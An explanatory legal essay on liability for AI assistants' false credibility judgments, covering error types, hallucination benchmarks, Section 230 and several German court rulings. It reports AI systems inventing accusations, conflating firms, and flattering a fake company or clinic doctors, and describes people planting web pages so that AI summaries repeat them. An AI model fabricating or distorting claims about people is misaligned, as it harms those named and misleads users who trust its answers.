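# Who answers for reputational harm when AI assistants judge credibility

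## What happens when an AI assistant judges whether someone can be trusted?

An AI assistant is a chatbot or an AI-written search summary that answers a user's question in its own sentences. People use assistants to check on others before dealing with them, for example by asking whether a company is a scam, a person has a criminal record or a news site is reliable. The answer is a credibility judgment because it states or implies how far the user should trust a named person, firm or source.

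Some of these judgments are false, and a false one can make a firm lose customers or a person lose a job. It is not settled who is responsible for that harm. Defamation law, which deals with false statements that damage someone's reputation, developed around human speakers and publishers, but no employee of an AI company writes an assistant's answer or reads it before the user does. Data protection law and credit-reporting law are also relevant, as is the long dispute over credit rating agencies such as Moody's and S&P, which publish judgments of how likely borrowers are to repay.

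Disputes of this kind are older than chatbots. *Libel by Chatbot?* (Browning, 2026), a law review article by a retired Texas appellate judge, traces lawsuits over search engines' autocomplete suggestions back to 2012. One German won a defamation suit after Google's autocomplete put "Scientology" and "fraud" after his name. A Japanese court ruled for a businessman whose name Google had completed with crimes he did not commit. Autocomplete suggests only a few words, whereas an assistant writes whole sentences, with reasons and often links, so a false accusation can look like the result of an enquiry.

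### From the question to the answer

Take an invented firm, Calder Roofing. A homeowner has a quote from Calder and types, "Is this company a scam?"

An assistant with access to search first turns the question into one or more queries, and a search index returns matching pages in ranked order. Suppose it returns five:

- Calder's own website
- the state's register of contractors, which shows that Calder holds a current licence
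- a review site on which three customers complain that work started late
- a court docket showing that one customer sued Calder over a leaking roof and that the judge dismissed the case
- a newspaper report that the state attorney general has sued another company, Calder Exteriors, for taking deposits and never starting work

The software gives the language model passages from these pages, along with the homeowner's question and standing instructions from the company that runs the assistant. The model then generates the answer a word or part of a word at a time, each time picking a likely continuation of all the text before it. Good passages make an accurate answer more likely, but the software doesn't compare the finished answer with the passages unless the developer has added a separate check.

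A sound answer based on these five pages would be that Calder has a licence, three reviewers complain of delays, a court dismissed one customer's suit over a leak, and there is no sign of fraud.

### Five errors

A fabrication is a claim that no source contains. The assistant might tell the homeowner that Calder lost its licence in 2022 after a fraud conviction, although no page mentions a conviction and none happened. Browning recounts a similar case involving Jonathan Turley, an American law professor. When another law professor was researching sexual harassment cases in the profession, ChatGPT produced a claim that Turley had harassed students. The answer cited a 2018 *Washington Post* article that does not exist and a trip to Alaska that never took place, and it put Turley on the faculty of Georgetown University Law Center, where he never taught. Careful readers look for a newspaper,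 a date and a place in a real report, so an invented report that includes them can be convincing.

Conflation attaches true facts about one person or firm to another. Here the assistant tells the homeowner that the attorney general has sued Calder Roofing for keeping deposits. The lawsuit is real and the newspaper reported it correctly, but the defendant is Calder Exteriors. Forrester (2026), in *Accurate Facts Can Still Produce A False AI Answer*, describes this as the way true facts become a false answer about someone. A link to the source may not expose the error, because the homeowner who clicks it finds a genuine report of a fraud suit against a firm called Calder and has to notice that the second word of the name is different.

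In a mischaracterisation, the assistant has the right firm and a real record but overstates or distorts what the record contains. For example, the docket shows a dismissed suit about a leak, but the assistant tells the homeowner that a court found Calder had defrauded a customer. A milder claim, such as "Calder faces legal action", is also wrong, since the case is over.

The assistant can also get every fact right and still give a harsh verdict without an adequate basis. Suppose a homeowner asks whether a roofing company is a scam, and the assistant finds that three customers waited too long for their roofers. If it answers that yes, the company appears to be a scam and should be avoided, it has wrongly inferred dishonesty from lateness. The wording of the question probably makes this worse, because the homeowner supplied the word "scam" and the assistant accepts it by simply answering yes.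 One of the harder problems in the field is whether a court should treat such a verdict as a false statement of fact or as an opinion.

An assistant can also vouch for someone who shouldn't be trusted. Suppose Calder really does take deposits and disappear, and its website falsely claims forty years in business and an industry award. The assistant summarises the website and describes Calder as an established, award-winning firm. The homeowner relies on that answer, pays a deposit and loses it. In this case the error harms the user rather than the firm.

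In July 2026 the American investigative newsroom ProPublica described an episode from its reporting on John Calce, a Texas businessman whose refinery startup, America First Refining, had secretly taken investment from Donald Trump Jr. Shortly before publishing the story, its reporters looked up another company Calce had incorporated, Brownsville Energy Storage Terminals. Its website advertised more than 850 employees and 28 million barrels of oil storage across six global hubs. The reporters had thought Calce was struggling to finance a single project, and the one who wrote the account briefly panicked that they had missed a major business.

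Google's AI Overview, the AI-written summary above the ordinary search results, supported the website's claims. A search for the company's name produced a long description of it. A search for an award the company claimed to have won produced an overview that listed Brownsville among the "recent notable recipients" and praised its rapid expansion.

The reporters checked further and found no trace online of the executives they looked up. The company's Texas phone numbers were dead, and other listings gave the same numbers for a baklava caterer, a taxi service and an OB-GYN office. The site's source code contained a leftover message inviting the builder to request a missing feature "in your next prompt". The domain registration led to Hostinger, which sells an AI website builder for $2.99 a month. Brownsville is a real limited liability company, but everything on the site appeared to be fictional.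 Hostinger took the site down after ProPublica asked about it. A lawyer for America First Refining said that the firm had no connection with the site and had not authorised the use of its address there. The reporters never learned who had built the site or why.

Google told ProPublica that the web may have no good page answering a search this unusual. That is a fair description of the technical problem, and small roofing firms are normally in this position. When few pages mention a firm, its own website can supply nearly the whole answer. ProPublica also describes how a BBC reporter published a made-up article naming himself the best tech journalist at eating hot dogs, which Google's AI and ChatGPT soon repeated. A competitor could presumably plant an accusation the same way. The ProPublica reporters avoided the error because they check claims for a living and had weeks of research on Calce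 to compare with the website, while a homeowner with a leaking roof has neither that experience nor that research.

### The people in the chain

Several parties help produce the answer that damages the roofer's reputation. The developer builds the model, and the deployer offers it to the public in a product. Google does both when it uses its own model in AI Overviews. The roles are split when, for example, a home-repair app rents a model from a large laboratory. The app's owner then chooses the search tool and writes the standing instructions, while the laboratory's training largely determines how readily the model guesses.

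The people behind the sources may also share the blame, including reviewers, the newspaper, the court clerk and whoever built the website. Their share depends on the error. If the assistant fabricated a claim, there is no source to blame. If it conflated two firms or distorted a record, the original source may have been entirely accurate. If someone planted a page, that person is the main wrongdoer and may be impossible to find, as in the Brownsville case.

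The user frames the question and reads the answer, which other people may then repeat. The homeowner posts on a neighbourhood forum that Calder has a fraud conviction, and another assistant may later retrieve the post and treat it as independent evidence. American law generally holds someone who repeats a defamatory statement as responsible as the person who first made it, although Section 230, a statute on information that others provide online, limits that rule on the internet.

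The person judged is often the last to find out. Turley, for example, learned of the accusation against him from a colleague. The subject of a newspaper libel can see it in print, but an assistant's answer appears on one user's screen, and the next user may get different wording or no accusation at all.

### What a defamation claimant must prove

In the United States, a defamation claimant must generally prove that the defendant published a false statement of fact about them to someone else, with some degree of fault, and that it caused harm.

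Truth defeats a defamation claim, and showing that the words were only opinion generally does too. The statement must identify the claimant. An answer that attributes facts about Calder Exteriors to Calder Roofing meets this requirement because it names Calder Roofing. The statement must also be published, which means communicated to at least one person other than its subject. A homeowner reading the answer is enough, but if Calder Roofing's owner typed the question herself and nobody else saw the reply, there was no publication.

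The fault a plaintiff must prove depends on who is suing. A private person usually has to prove at least negligence, a failure to take reasonable care. A public figure must prove actual malice, which means that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. Spite is not required. Both tests depend on a person's mistake or state of mind. Browning asks whether rules that presuppose a human speaker with a human state of mind still fit when a machine produced the statement.

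To prove harm, the claimant may have to show concrete losses, such as cancelled contracts. For some grave accusations, including serious crime and dishonesty in one's trade, many states let a jury presume harm, within constitutional limits.

These elements differ in other countries. In England the defendant has to prove that the statement was true, and the claimant must show that its publication caused or was likely to cause serious harm. German courts can order someone to stop spreading a false statement without finding them at fault. According to Forrester, two German courts now treat AI answers as the platform's own speech.

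None of this helps the homeowner who lost a deposit to Calder after it was falsely praised, because praise does not damage the reputation of the firm it describes. That homeowner needs a different kind of claim, closer to the ones investors have brought against credit rating agencies.

### How often assistants err

The most systematic figures come from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced its benchmark, which originally had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health, business and software. An automated system drew the questions from authoritative publications, and each had one short, exact answer, such as a date or a number. The models had no search tools. They were told to answer only if they were confident, and that declining was better than being wrong. A separate model then sorted each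 reply as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted.

From these counts the company computes what it calls the hallucination rate:

incorrect ÷ (incorrect + partially correct + not attempted)

The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions that the model did not answer correctly, so it can be high for a model that is seldom wrong overall. In the 2025 results, GPT-5 answered 39% of the questions correctly and had a hallucination rate of 81%. It therefore gave wrong answers to 81% of the remaining 61%, or about 49% of all questions.

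The current version of the test has 3,000 questions. According to *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores, so results from before and after October 2026 are not directly comparable. The same page gives a net score, the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of incorrect ones. The table's remaining figures, marked "about", are calculated from that score and the figures in Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026).

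| Model | Correct | Hallucination rate | Wrong answers, share of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | about 57% | about 12% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | about 65% | 50% | about 17% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | 11% | about 4–5% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | 4% | about 2% |

Claude Fable 5.2 has the most correct answers of any model on the test, but it gives a wrong answer to more than half of the questions it does not get right. Gemini 4 Argon gets far fewer right and hardly ever guesses. Developers have some control over how often their models guess wrongly. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that OpenAI had cut the rate from 92% in GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% in GPT-6 Astra without losing accuracy. The rate has since risen, and in November Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) put it at 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for the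 cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol.

The rate can rise without an increase in wrong answers, because it measures wrong answers as a share of the questions a model either got wrong or declined. A model that gets 60 of 100 questions right, gets 20 wrong, and declines 20 has a rate of 20 out of 40, or 50%. If its successor correctly answers ten of the declined questions and still gets 20 wrong, the rate rises to 20 out of 30, or 67%.

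The hallucination rate is still the more informative number for Calder Roofing. A model has probably learned a lot about Moody's in training and almost nothing about one local roofer, so without search it almost certainly cannot answer the homeowner's question from memory. The rate measures what models do with such questions. But it does not apply directly here, because the test asks for exact facts in professional fields, never whether a named firm is honest, and real users seldom tell an assistant to decline when unsure. Search gives the model information to work from, but the model may then mix up two Calders or rely on a fake website.

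Evidence on assistants that do search is patchier. ProPublica cites a *New York Times* report from April 2026 on an analysis that found AI Overviews accurate about nine times in ten. The *Times* noted that, at Google's volume, this still meant tens of millions of wrong answers every hour. Google said the study had "serious holes". The European Broadcasting Union, an association of public broadcasters, found that assistants misrepresented news content in 45% of the cases it evaluated, according to the data-visualisation site Voronoi. The two studies measured different things, and an assistant can misrepresent an article while still getting the user's main question right. The broadcasters' figure is more worrying for someone named in an article, since it comes closer to measuring mischaracterisation. Neither study counted false accusations against named people or firms.

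Researchers have tested credibility judgments more directly for news sites, because expert ratings exist for comparison. *Decoding AI Judgment* (Loru, Nudo and colleagues, 2025) compares the ratings of three models of that period, Gemini 1.5 Flash, GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1, with those of NewsGuard and Media Bias/Fact Check, two organisations that grade news outlets. It reports patterns in the keywords of the models' assessments that tie credibility to particular features of language. If a model relies on such features, a fluent fake site like the Brownsville one has an advantage over an honest firm with a clumsy website. Even full agreement with the experts would not prove a model's judgments correct, because NewsGuard's grades are themselves judgments about who deserves trust, and a model that matched them perfectly would also reproduce any mistakes in them.

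## Is the assistant's answer the company's own statement?

Suppose an assistant tells the homeowner that Calder Roofing has a fraud conviction, and Calder sues the company that runs the assistant. The company will probably argue first that it only passed on information from elsewhere. A newspaper cannot argue this, because it answers for everything it prints, including readers' letters, but internet services often can. American law protects them almost completely when other people wrote the words, and European law generally protects them until someone complains. An assistant's answer doesn't fit the rules for newspapers or internet services well, because its sentences are new but draw on pages that other people wrote.

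### Section 230 and the creator of the content

In 1995, a New York court treated the online service Prodigy as the publisher of a user's post, partly because Prodigy moderated its message boards. A service that removed some bad posts therefore seemed to run a greater risk than one that removed none. Congress passed Section 230 the next year. Under the statute, courts may not treat the provider or user of an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that came from another "information content provider", which means any person or entity responsible, in whole or in part, for creating or developing the information. A statement can therefore have more than one creator, and the statute does not protect a service for a statement it helped create.

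To decide whether a service helped develop content, courts ask if it contributed materially to what makes the content unlawful. The best-known example is a 2008 case about Roommates.com, a website for finding flatmates. The site made users state their sex, sexual orientation and whether they had children, and then matched people on the answers, which housing law may forbid. A federal appeals court held that the site had helped develop that part of each profile. The site kept its protection for a free-text box in which users wrote whatever they liked.

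Ordinary search results pass this test easily because the words come from the pages listed. Even a badly cut excerpt can pass. Colin O'Kroley searched for his own name on Google and found it directly after the words "indecency with a child". Google's software had run together two adjacent entries from a legal digest, one for his lawsuit, *O'Kroley v. Pringles*, and one for an unrelated criminal case. In 2016 a federal appeals court ruled for Google. The court held that automated changes such as removing spaces did not contribute materially to the supposed libel, and neither did leaving the result up after O'Kroley complained. In the United States, therefore, a company does not normally lose its protection by leaving material up after a complaint.

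Three years later, another appeals court applied the same reasoning to maps. Locksmiths complained that Google, Microsoft and Yahoo turned the vague location claims of scam locksmiths into precise pins on a map. The court held that Section 230 covered the pins, because the software derived them from other people's information by a neutral method that treated honest and dishonest locksmiths alike.

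### Whether the protection extends to generated text

Eugene Volokh, an American law professor, argues in *Large Libel Models ruling in Germany allowing liability against Google AI* that Section 230 does not shield AI companies from liability for what their programs write. In Volokh's view, Congress chose to shield companies that carry other people's messages but made no such choice for companies that create messages no third party expressed. A program that produces a damaging accusation from text containing none surely contributes materially to what makes the accusation unlawful. Volokh adds that in the usual Section 230 case the person who wrote the post remains liable, at least in theory, even if that person is hard to find or has no money. Nobody wrote the claim that Calder lost its licence after a fraud conviction, so immunity for the AI company would leave Calder with no one to sue.

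Derek Bambauer, a law professor, and Mihai Surdeanu, a computer scientist, argued instead in *Authorbots* (2023) that Section 230 would probably protect the companies that create, distribute and host services such as ChatGPT in many cases, and that this would generally be good. They knew that most commentators disagreed, including the statute's principal drafters. The locksmith case suggests one argument for their view. Like the mapping software in that case, a language model transforms information that other people supplied, using a method that applies equally to honest and dishonest firms, and only when a user asks. If a company's software can turn a vague address into an exact map pin without making the company the pin's creator, perhaps the same is true when software turns five web pages into a paragraph.

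The analogy works best when an answer stays close to its sources. If a reviewer falsely writes that Calder stole a deposit, and the assistant reports that one reviewer accuses Calder of stealing a deposit, the accusation comes from the reviewer. Volokh's argument is weaker here because the source contains the accusation. The analogy is weakest for fabrication. In O'Kroley's case, every word in the excerpt existed on the page, and anyone who opened the page could see the mistake, but no page mentions a conviction of Calder. Conflation falls in between because the fraud suit against Calder Exteriors is real, but only the assistant connected it to Calder Roofing.

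In a 2023 Supreme Court hearing, Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that AI that writes poems or polemics goes beyond picking, choosing, analysing or digesting content, and so falls outside Section 230's protection. But an AI search summary is arguably a digest, which by the same reasoning could be protected. The Court decided the case, *Gonzalez v. Google*, without ruling on Section 230.

No American court appears to have decided whether Section 230 covers a defamatory answer that an assistant wrote. OpenAI won a defamation case in Georgia in 2025 on other grounds, and Google's motion to dismiss a suit by the activist Robby Starbuck did not rest on Section 230. A defendant with a strong claim to immunity would normally raise it at once, since it can end a case before the expensive stages. Both companies relied on other defences, which suggests that their lawyers have doubts about this one.

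### Direct and indirect responsibility

German courts have gone further, using older rules on who must stop an unlawful interference with another person's rights. A regional court in Munich, LG München I (2026), applied these rules to Google. A direct interferer causes the harm by its own conduct. An indirect interferer knowingly contributes to harm that somebody else does, for example by hosting the page on which another person posts a libel. A court can order either to stop without finding fault, but it can order an indirect interferer to stop only if that party failed to make checks that the court could reasonably expect of it. The duty to check usually starts with a complaint.

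In 2018 the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, put search engines in the indirect category and gave them an especially light duty. An operator has to act only once it has specific notice of a violation that is obvious at first glance. The duty is light because the operator has no contact with the people who wrote the pages it lists and cannot investigate what they wrote, and because people could hardly use the internet without search engines.

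A service loses this treatment if it makes someone else's content its own. The test is whether a reasonable average user, looking at all the circumstances, would think the service had visibly taken responsibility for the content. The Federal Court of Justice has told lower courts to be cautious about finding that a service has done so.

EU law adds the hosting privilege, now in Article 6 of the Digital Services Act. A company that stores information at a user's request is not liable for it as long as the company does not know that the information is illegal and, once it learns, acts quickly to remove it. Under Article 6, national courts may still order a host to end or prevent a violation. Munich's higher regional court, OLG München (2026), applied this rule to fake social media profiles. Such an order may require the network to remove the profiles the victim has reported and later ones that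 are essentially the same, without a fresh complaint. The privilege therefore protects hosts less against injunctions than against damages, and it applies only to information that someone else supplied.

### The publisher and the scam warning

The claimants in Munich were a publishing house with twelve imprints and its subsidiary GeraMond, which publishes books and magazines on technology and history. The publishing house sells through an online shop called Verlagshaus24. When someone typed the shop's name into Google, autocomplete suggested adding "Betrugsmasche" (scam). On 20 January 2026, a search with that word produced an AI Overview that began with "Yes" and described the publisher as known for dubious business practices and often perceived as a scam. A second search on 26 January produced a similar text, which also began with "Yes".

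The overviews described the publisher as luring customers into subscription traps, demanding money that customers had already paid, changing its name and web address to avoid identification, withholding digital content and ignoring letters. One also described it as billing people for "company entries" and "Premium Gold" packages after telephone calls that never happened, although it publishes magazines on technology and history. Both overviews linked the publisher to other companies. The first source they cited was a law firm's article warning readers about one of those companies, and the article did not mention the publisher. The claimants supplied a sworn statement that they had no connection with the other companies. According to PPC Land, a trade publication on online advertising, the statement came from the German publishers' and booksellers' association.

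The claimants' lawyers wrote to Google on 2 February, also by email, and demanded a binding promise to stop. Google replied the same day that it could not process complaints sent to that address and referred the lawyers to an online form, which they used to send the complaint again. On 10 February the search still produced much the same text, and on 24 February Google asked for more information. By the time of the judgment, a new version of the overview warned users not to confuse the publisher with the dubious firm.

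Google argued that its search engine automatically displayed third parties' information, and that summarising this information did not make it Google's own. On this view, Google was at most an indirect interferer, liable only after notice of an obvious violation. It said the complaints had not given it such notice, because nobody could see at a glance that the publisher had no link to the other companies. Google also denied that the statements were false, and produced reviews and forum posts in which customers complained of undelivered subscriptions, unjustified reminders and poor service. Finally, it said that the text had disappeared after a machine-learning update, so there was no risk of repetition and no urgency.

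### Why the court treated the overview as Google's statement

The judges first considered the form of the answer. Search results are links and short excerpts, but the overview answered the question with a "Yes", listed the features of the supposed scam under its own heading and advised readers what to do. None of the sources had that structure. Google had to accept the output as its own because it had introduced the AI and offered it to users, and only Google could influence its algorithms.

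LG München I gave most weight to what the overview said. The claims that the publisher was connected with the other companies and constantly changed its name appeared only in the overview, not on any linked page. Some of the other accusations, such as the locked digital content, may have come from customer reviews, but the court held that Google had made these its own as well, because the overview put them into words that no reviewer had used. Under this ruling, an operator could therefore be liable when its assistant rephrases a false review. Volokh's argument about text "that entirely lacks such accusations" does not need to go that far.

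Google's lawyers had argued at the hearing that users know AI answers can be wrong and can check them by opening the links. The court answered that under German press law, a false headline that makes sense by itself can be unlawful even if the article inside corrects it, because some people read only the front page. The overview also made sense by itself and gave no hint that it might be unreliable. The judges added that the summary would have little point if users had to check every link.

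The 2018 ruling on search engines did not help Google either. Links alone make the mass of information on the internet manageable, so people can do without AI summaries, however convenient they find them. Google could also check a summary against its source pages without contacting their authors. It claimed that liability would make AI in search impossible but gave no evidence.

The court similarly distinguished a 2013 decision on autocomplete, in which the Federal Court of Justice had accepted that suggestions are the search engine's own content but had required the operator to act only after a complaint. The Munich judges reasoned that autocomplete suggests a question, whereas the overview formulates an answer. They also argued that if Google had to correct only obvious violations, the publisher would have no remedy for a false statement that took some work to disprove, because it could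 not sue the law firm or the reviewers over statements they had never made.

The court left open whether a company should have to check an overview only after receiving notice. It did not have to decide, because the publisher had complained through two channels and Google had still not compared the text with its sources. Whether a company is responsible for a false overview before anyone complains is therefore less clear than the label "direct interferer" suggests. The German law firm Grünecker suggests in *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026) that the duty to check after a complaint may eventually matter more to search companies than the question of authorship.

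The court concluded on these grounds that Google was doing more than hosting, and denied it the hosting privilege. It also held that data protection law did not apply to the claim, because both claimants were companies, and that under the EU's AI Act they could only complain to a regulator.

### Opinion, and the claims that failed

The court classed the overview's opening sentence, which mixed fact with judgment, as an opinion. German constitutional law protects even harsh or unexplained opinions, so the court had to weigh Google's freedom of expression against the publisher's reputation. The publisher won because the opinion rested mainly on the publisher's supposed link to the other companies, which the court had to treat as untrue. The judges also gave Google's freedom of expression less weight because an algorithm had generated the opinion and no person had formed it. They saw Google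 as mainly doing business by offering AI search, and only secondarily taking part in public debate.

Other claims, such as the allegation that the publisher ignored letters, were statements of fact. When such a statement damages a reputation, German law requires the speaker to prove it is true. Google relied on the customer reviews, but the judges held that posts by unknown users on review sites could not prove what they alleged.

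The court rejected two of the publisher's requests. The first concerned the overview's statement that the publisher worked with a particular debt collection company. The court did not think this damaging enough to shift the burden of proof, and the publisher had not shown that it was false. The publisher also asked the court to ban the statement that it sold subscriptions and collected debts in a dubious way. Neither overview contained that statement, and a court cannot forbid a conclusion that readers may draw for themselves.

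### The order and the appeal

The court issued an interim injunction forbidding Google to assert or spread the listed statements as they had appeared in the two overviews. A court can punish each breach with a fine of up to €250,000, paid to the state, not the publisher, or with detention of Google's managing directors for up to six months. The judges awarded no damages because the publisher had asked only for an order to stop. Google has to pay 80% of the court costs. The judges refused to limit the injunction to Germany because other EU countries recognise such judgments.

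The judges also rejected the argument that the problem had resolved itself. Google had not given a promise backed by a penalty, the usual way to remove the risk of repetition in German law, and could not rule out that its system would produce the old text again.

Tech Times' *Google Will Appeal a German Ruling That Makes It Legally Liable* (2026) reported that Google announced an appeal on 12 June 2026. Nieuws.nl's *Google gaat in beroep tegen Duitse AI-aansprakelijkheid* (2026), a news-agency report from the same day, noted that the case could affect other AI developers. The appeal does not appear to have been decided by early December. These proceedings will end at Munich's higher regional court, because German procedure does not allow a further appeal to the Federal Court of Justice, the country's highest civil court, in interim injunction cases. The Federal Court of Justice will probably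 get its first chance to rule on AI answers in a different case.

### Other German rulings

Four other German courts ruled on the output of AI systems between September 2025 and June 2026, under a mixture of laws.

| Court and date | AI output | Law | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frankfurt, 10 September 2025 | AI Overview on penis enlargement surgery | Antitrust law | Court dismissed the application |
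| Hamburg, 23 September 2025 | Post by the chatbot Grok about an association's funding | Personality right, as in Munich | Interim injunction |
| Hamm, 12 May 2026 | Clinic chatbot's claims about its doctors' qualifications | Unfair-competition law | Injunction, not final |
| Berlin, 1 June 2026 | AI search answers listing imitations of branded perfumes | EU trade mark law and unfair-competition law | Court dismissed the application |

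In Frankfurt, a group of doctors complained that an AI Overview misdescribed an operation. PPC Land's *German court dismisses surgeons AI Overview lawsuit* reports that the judges thought it entirely possible that a false overview could unlawfully obstruct other businesses, given Google's dominance in search, but found that this one was not false when read as a whole. The legal theory is useful to a firm whose customers now read Google's answer and never reach its website, which heise online's *Lawsuit against Google AI* calls the "zero-click" effect. The theory would be of little use against a small AI company, because the claim depends on the defendant's market power.

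The Hamburg case is closer to Munich's. Grok, xAI's chatbot, replies to users from its own account on the social network X. In August 2025 it listed Campact, a German campaigning association, among organisations that depended on state money, and added that much of Campact's funding came from the federal budget. Campact denied receiving any. LG Hamburg (2025) held that the account's operator had made the statement its own by presenting it on the account. Grok describes its answers as based on facts, so the judges expected users to take them as factual. But the order is a weak precedent for a contested case, because the court gave its reasons on authorship in two sentences, without a hearing, and the operator had offered no evidence that the claim was true.

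In the Hamm case, a consumer association sued over a chatbot's false praise. A visitor to a cosmetic clinic's website asked its chatbot whether the two doctors who ran the clinic, known to the public as Dr. Rick and Dr. Nick, were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery. The chatbot confirmed that they were and offered an appointment. Neither doctor had specialist training, and two of the three titles the chatbot gave them do not exist.

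The clinic argued that the chatbot worked autonomously, that an outside contractor had built it, and that the contractor had trained it only on the clinic's own accurate texts. OLG Hamm, the higher regional court, held that these points made no difference because the chatbot was a technical means by which the clinic spoke to customers. The clinic had shown its control over the chatbot by adding an instruction and a filter for the word "specialist" after the complaint. The judges also doubted that customers distrust chatbots. They thought that many people trust a machine more than a person, and that a clinic expecting distrust would hardly have installed a chatbot.

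This ruling shows one possible route for the homeowner whom an assistant misled by praising a bad roofer. If the praise had come from the roofer's own chatbot, German consumer associations could sue the roofer. Suing over praise from an independent assistant would be harder, because the law covers conduct that promotes the defendant's own business or one the defendant is trying to help. DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) compares the ruling with a 2024 decision in which a British Columbia tribunal rejected Air Canada's suggestion that its chatbot was itself responsible for giving wrong information about fares.

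According to CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V.v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026), the Hamm judgment was not final in June 2026, and the court had allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice. An appeal would not settle the Munich question, because the Hamm case concerns what a business's own chatbot tells customers about that business.

### The Berlin ruling

Four days after the Munich judgment, a Berlin court took nearly the opposite view of the same product. A perfume distributor had objected to AI Overviews, and to answers in Google's separate AI Mode, that named cheap imitations of its brands and linked to their sellers. LG Berlin II (2026) found that a reasonably attentive user sees such a text as a new format for search results and does not expect Google to create its own content. The court said Google had no decisive influence on the text's content, which depended on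 what third parties had published.

*When AI Answers Are No Longer Privileged* (2026), a comparison by the law firm SKW Schwarz, treats the two judgments as compatible, and there is a good argument for this. Trade mark liability depends on whether a company uses a brand in its own commercial communication. Google sells no perfume, and nobody would think it was advertising any. The perfume answers also largely matched the pages behind them, whereas the Munich overview contained accusations with no source. A court could accept both rulings by holding that a company answers for what its AI adds to the sources.

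The courts, though, disagree on two factual points that do not depend on the statute. The Munich judges thought that only Google could influence the algorithms, while the Berlin judges thought that Google did not steer the content. They also disagreed about what an ordinary user believes when reading an overview. Grünecker prefers the Berlin approach because it fits the traditional European distinction between authors and intermediaries, and because strict liability for every answer would encourage companies to restrict too much. In *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks*, Giovanni Vetrugno, an auditor who teaches private law in Milan, sees the Munich, Frankfurt, Hamburg and Hamm rulings as converging, but he leaves out Berlin. The common ground in the rulings against AI operators is control over the system.

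The Hamm judges did not decide whether a company is still responsible when the user asks a leading question, because the questions to the clinic's chatbot had been neutral. In a copyright case, LG München I (2025) held the operators of a language model responsible for its output unless the user had provoked it, and simple prompts do not count as provocation. By that standard, a homeowner who asks whether Calder is a scam has probably not provoked a false accusation. Google would have had particular trouble blaming the user in the publisher's case, since its own software had suggested the word "scam".

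### When someone repeats the answer

Section 230 protects users as well as companies. In 2006 the California Supreme Court applied it to Ilena Rosenthal, a campaigner who had posted another person's defamatory article in internet newsgroups. A homeowner who pastes the assistant's answer about Calder into a neighbourhood forum, word for word, could make the same defence. Volokh's argument would help her, because if the AI company created the accusation, she only passed on information from another provider.

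The defence does not cover anything the homeowner adds, such as a comment that Calder's owners are crooks. It also does not cover a printed leaflet or a conversation over the fence, where the ordinary rule on repeating a libel still applies. Her questions may count against her if they helped shape the accusation. Bambauer and Surdeanu warned that users face more legal risk from generated text than people commonly believe.

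A business that rents a model is in a similar position, with a weaker defence. The owner of the home-repair app can argue that the laboratory's model wrote the answer. But the owner wrote the standing instructions, chose the search tool and showed customers the answer, so a court may well find that the owner created it "in part".

German courts are stricter with businesses, as the Hamm clinic found when it tried to blame its contractor. In 2024 a regional court in Kiel ruled on a similar question without a chatbot. A business-information portal's software had matched an official notice to the wrong company and reported that the company faced deletion from the register for lack of assets, which was in effect a false judgment of its credibility. The court held the portal directly responsible because it had chosen to publish automatically and the mistaken report was its own content.

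German law is more lenient toward private people in one respect. Anyone who spreads a damaging factual claim may have to show that it is true, but since 1991 the Federal Constitutional Court has allowed ordinary citizens to rely on unrefuted press reports, because otherwise they could hardly discuss the news. No German court appears to have extended this to an AI answer. The case for doing so is weak, because the homeowner's assistant has no editors with a duty to check, as a newspaper does.

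## When is a verdict on someone's honesty a false statement of fact?

A company responsible for its assistant's words can still argue that those words didn't state a fact. American defamation law covers false statements of fact, and "Calder Roofing is a scam" is harder to test against evidence than "Calder Roofing lost its licence in 2022". The company can also argue that nobody takes the assistant's answers as fact because it warns users about errors. In 2025 that argument helped OpenAI win the first thoroughly reasoned American judgment on a chatbot's alleged libel.

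### The line between fact and opinion

The leading American case grew out of a fight at a school wrestling match in Ohio in 1974. The state's high school athletics association heard evidence from the home team's coach, Michael Milkovich, and put the team on probation. Milkovich later testified in court too, and the court lifted the probation. The next day, a local newspaper columnist wrote that anyone who had been at the match knew in his heart that Milkovich had lied under oath at the hearing. Milkovich sued, and an Ohio appeals court held that the column was constitutionally protected opinion.

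In *Milkovich v. Lorain Journal* (1990), the U.S. Supreme Court reversed that decision and refused to exempt statements from defamation law just because the speaker labels them opinions. Someone who says "In my opinion, Jones is a liar" implies that he knows facts showing that Jones lied, and calling it an opinion does not remove that implication. The Court contrasted that statement with the claim that a mayor shows his ignorance by accepting the teachings of Marx and Lenin, which no evidence could prove false.

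A court therefore asks whether evidence could prove the statement false, and whether a reasonable reader would take it to state or imply actual facts about the person. The column met both conditions, since a jury could compare Milkovich's testimony with what other witnesses saw, and nothing in the column's language signalled exaggeration. Much harsh language does not meet both. In 1970 the Court had ruled for a newspaper that reported people at a public meeting calling a property developer's negotiating position "blackmail", because no reader would have thought they were accusing him of the crime.

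A speaker who gives the true basis for an opinion is usually safe from a defamation claim. The Restatement (Second) of Torts, an influential summary of American law, allows a claim over an opinion only if it implies undisclosed defamatory facts. "Calder is dishonest" suggests that the speaker knows such facts. "Calder is dishonest, because it started my roof three weeks late" gives readers the evidence and lets them see that it is weak. Under *Milkovich*, an opinion may still imply a false fact if its stated basis is incorrect or incomplete, or if the speaker's assessment of that basis is wrong.

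Scholars have disagreed about how much constitutional protection for opinion survived the 1990 *Milkovich* decision. Sussman's *Milkovich Revisited* argued that the protection had survived and that several law reviews had misread the case. *After Milkovich* (1998) reported that most courts thought the decision had changed only the terminology. The article itself argued that purely subjective judgments have no absolute protection, and that a jury should decide whenever a reasonable reader could take the words as factual. *You Can't Be Serious*, a law review article on statements that are plausibly not meant literally, calls the decision "murky".

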